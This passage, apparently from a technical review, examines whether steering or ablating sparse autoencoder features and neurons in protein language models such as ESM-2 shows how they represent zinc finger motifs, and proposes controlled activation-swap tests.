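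| Features raised | Matching regions in 180 sequences |
|---|---|
| The two with the highest recall | 24 |
| The one with the highest recall | 3 |
| One or two chosen at random | 0 |
| None | 0 |

The results for two features are far too strong to be luck, but the result for one other feature could be luck. All three of its matches were in the steered group, which would happen about one time in eight if steering had no effect.

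But the two features might only have made cysteine and histidine more common. If all amino acids were equally common, 180 random sequences of these lengths would contain about 0.14 complete C2H2 motifs. If one feature raised cysteine to 18% of residues, the expected number would be about 2. If the other feature raised histidine to 18% as well, it would be about 23. These last two numbers are close to the observed 3 and 24, even though they assume the residues are in random order.

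A simple control would be to shuffle each steered sequence and search it again. Shuffling keeps the composition but destroys the order, so about as many matches would remain if composition alone explained them. There is some evidence that it doesn't, since ESMFold predicts a hairpin of two strands near a helix, as in a real zinc finger, for several of the steered sequences. But these are selected examples, and Villegas Garcia and Ansuini don't give the share of all 180 sequences with this predicted structure.

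Hinjos and Urcelay took the feature in Simon and Zou's SAE that best detects C2H2 zinc fingers (F1 = 0.907) and set it to a fixed value at every position. The values ranged from 1, the feature's highest level on real proteins, to 8. In half of the runs, they also used their diffusion model to make the altered vectors more typical of ESM-2. None of the 1,600 steered sequences contained a complete motif, whereas a success rate of 3 in 180 would have given about 27.

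However, their procedure made a motif very hard to produce. They hid every residue in every round, so the model received only masks. The rounds were also independent, so a cysteine sampled in one round couldn't help the model place a histidine in the next. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini fed each sequence back into the model, which made this kind of coordination possible.

Hinjos and Urcelay offer the related explanation that pushing every position in the same way can change which amino acids appear but not how they are arranged. Their results for other structures fit this. A helix depends mostly on which amino acids are close together, and raising a helix feature to 1 increased the share of residues in helices from 54% to 73% without the diffusion model. Raising a strand feature increased the share in strands only from 0.1% to 11%, even at the strongest setting.

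Steering with the zinc finger feature raised the share of sequences that could be at least partly aligned with Pfam's zinc finger profile from about two thirds to as much as 99%. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the closer resemblance in the diffusion model runs to extra histidine. A partial alignment is weak evidence of a zinc finger, since most sequences had one even without steering.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

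An SAE feature has one set of weights that determines when it is active and a separate direction that it adds to the residue's vector. Its F1 depends only on the weights, while the effect of raising its activation depends on the direction and how later layers use it. Training makes the direction useful for reconstructing the vectors, but doesn't require it to change the model's predictions in any particular way.

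Similarly, a row of the matrix A determines when a feed-forward neuron is active, and a column of B determines what it adds. An embedding component uses the same axis for both, but later layers may give that axis little weight.

The units that best detect a concept could differ from those that best control the model's output. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* that a high correlation between a concept and a feature from a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) didn't guarantee that the feature could control what the model generated. Ordered SAEs, which arrange their features in a hierarchy, more reliably identified features that could steer the model, but their activations were harder to interpret.

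One solution is to choose features by their effects. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* selects candidate features, then tests them by intervention. Steering with the key features raised the enzyme activity predicted for the generated sequences. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the input sequence fixed, so changes in amino acid composition can't explain its results. Steering with SAE features made ESMFold predict structures with more of their surface exposed to water.

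The jump from 3 matches to 24 suggests that generating a zinc finger takes more than one unit, whether the features provide cysteine and histidine or something more complex. But neither zinc finger study changed single neurons. Raising an SAE feature usually changes many of the 320 embedding components at once, so even complete success would be evidence for directions rather than neurons. Banerjee and colleagues steered neurons directly, but in groups.

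### What removing a neuron can show

Removing a neuron seems like a direct test of whether the model uses it, but the result can mislead in either direction.

Redundancy can hide a neuron's role. Suppose two neurons both activate on zinc fingers, and a later layer makes cysteine more likely if either one is active. Removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that the model uses neither. Redundancy could be why M-BERT still worked with half of a layer set to zero, although the model may not have needed those components.

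Removing a neuron can damage the model in general, which makes the neuron's role in representing a particular concept look larger than it is. For example, component 1542 of ESM-2 3B is so large that setting it to zero could make all the others several times as large after the next normalisation. The model would probably get worse at everything, including disordered regions, even if it never used the component to represent disorder. The same objection applies to Nori and colleagues' removal of half or more of ESM-2's query, key and value neurons.

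Liu and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much a control matters. They removed features from ESMFold's trunk and recorded the change in later features that seemed to depend on them. Removing the features had 1.42 times the effect of a control change of the same size, so about 70% of the effect could have come from disturbing the network rather than from removing those particular features.

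### A better test of use

A good test would change the neuron and compare the effect on predictions that should depend on the concept with the effect on predictions that shouldn't. For zinc fingers, a researcher could hide one cysteine at a time and record the probability that ESM-2 gives to cysteine, with and without the change. The change should have little effect on predictions for hidden cysteines outside zinc fingers or for other hidden residues. The table uses made-up falls in the log probability of the correct amino acid to show how this test would separate four explanations.

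| What the neuron does | Zinc finger cysteines | Other cysteines | Other residues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the model predict zinc fingers | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Helps the model predict any cysteine | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Affects most predictions | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Has a duplicate elsewhere | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A neuron that the model ignores would also produce the result in the last row. Changing neurons in groups of two, five and twenty would help distinguish an ignored neuron from one with duplicates, because the duplicated neuron's effect should appear once the group includes all the copies.

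Instead of setting the neuron to zero, the researcher could give it the value it has on a hidden cysteine outside a zinc finger, which keeps it in its normal range. The reverse swap would test whether the neuron can produce the effect, not only whether the model needs it. If the neuron is given its value from a zinc finger cysteine while the model predicts a hidden residue outside a zinc finger, the model should assign cysteine a higher probability at that position.

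The researcher should choose the neurons on one group of protein families and test them on others, and compare each neuron with a random one changed by the same amount. Making the same swap along the full-layer probe's direction would also help. If one neuron had nearly as large an effect as the whole direction, that would be strong evidence that the model relies on a single neuron for the concept. If it took hundreds of neurons to match the direction, the single neuron would be a minor part of the mechanism, even if its AUC were high. ESM-2 8M has only 1,920 embedding components and 7,680 feed-forward neurons across its layers, so testing all of them should be feasible.
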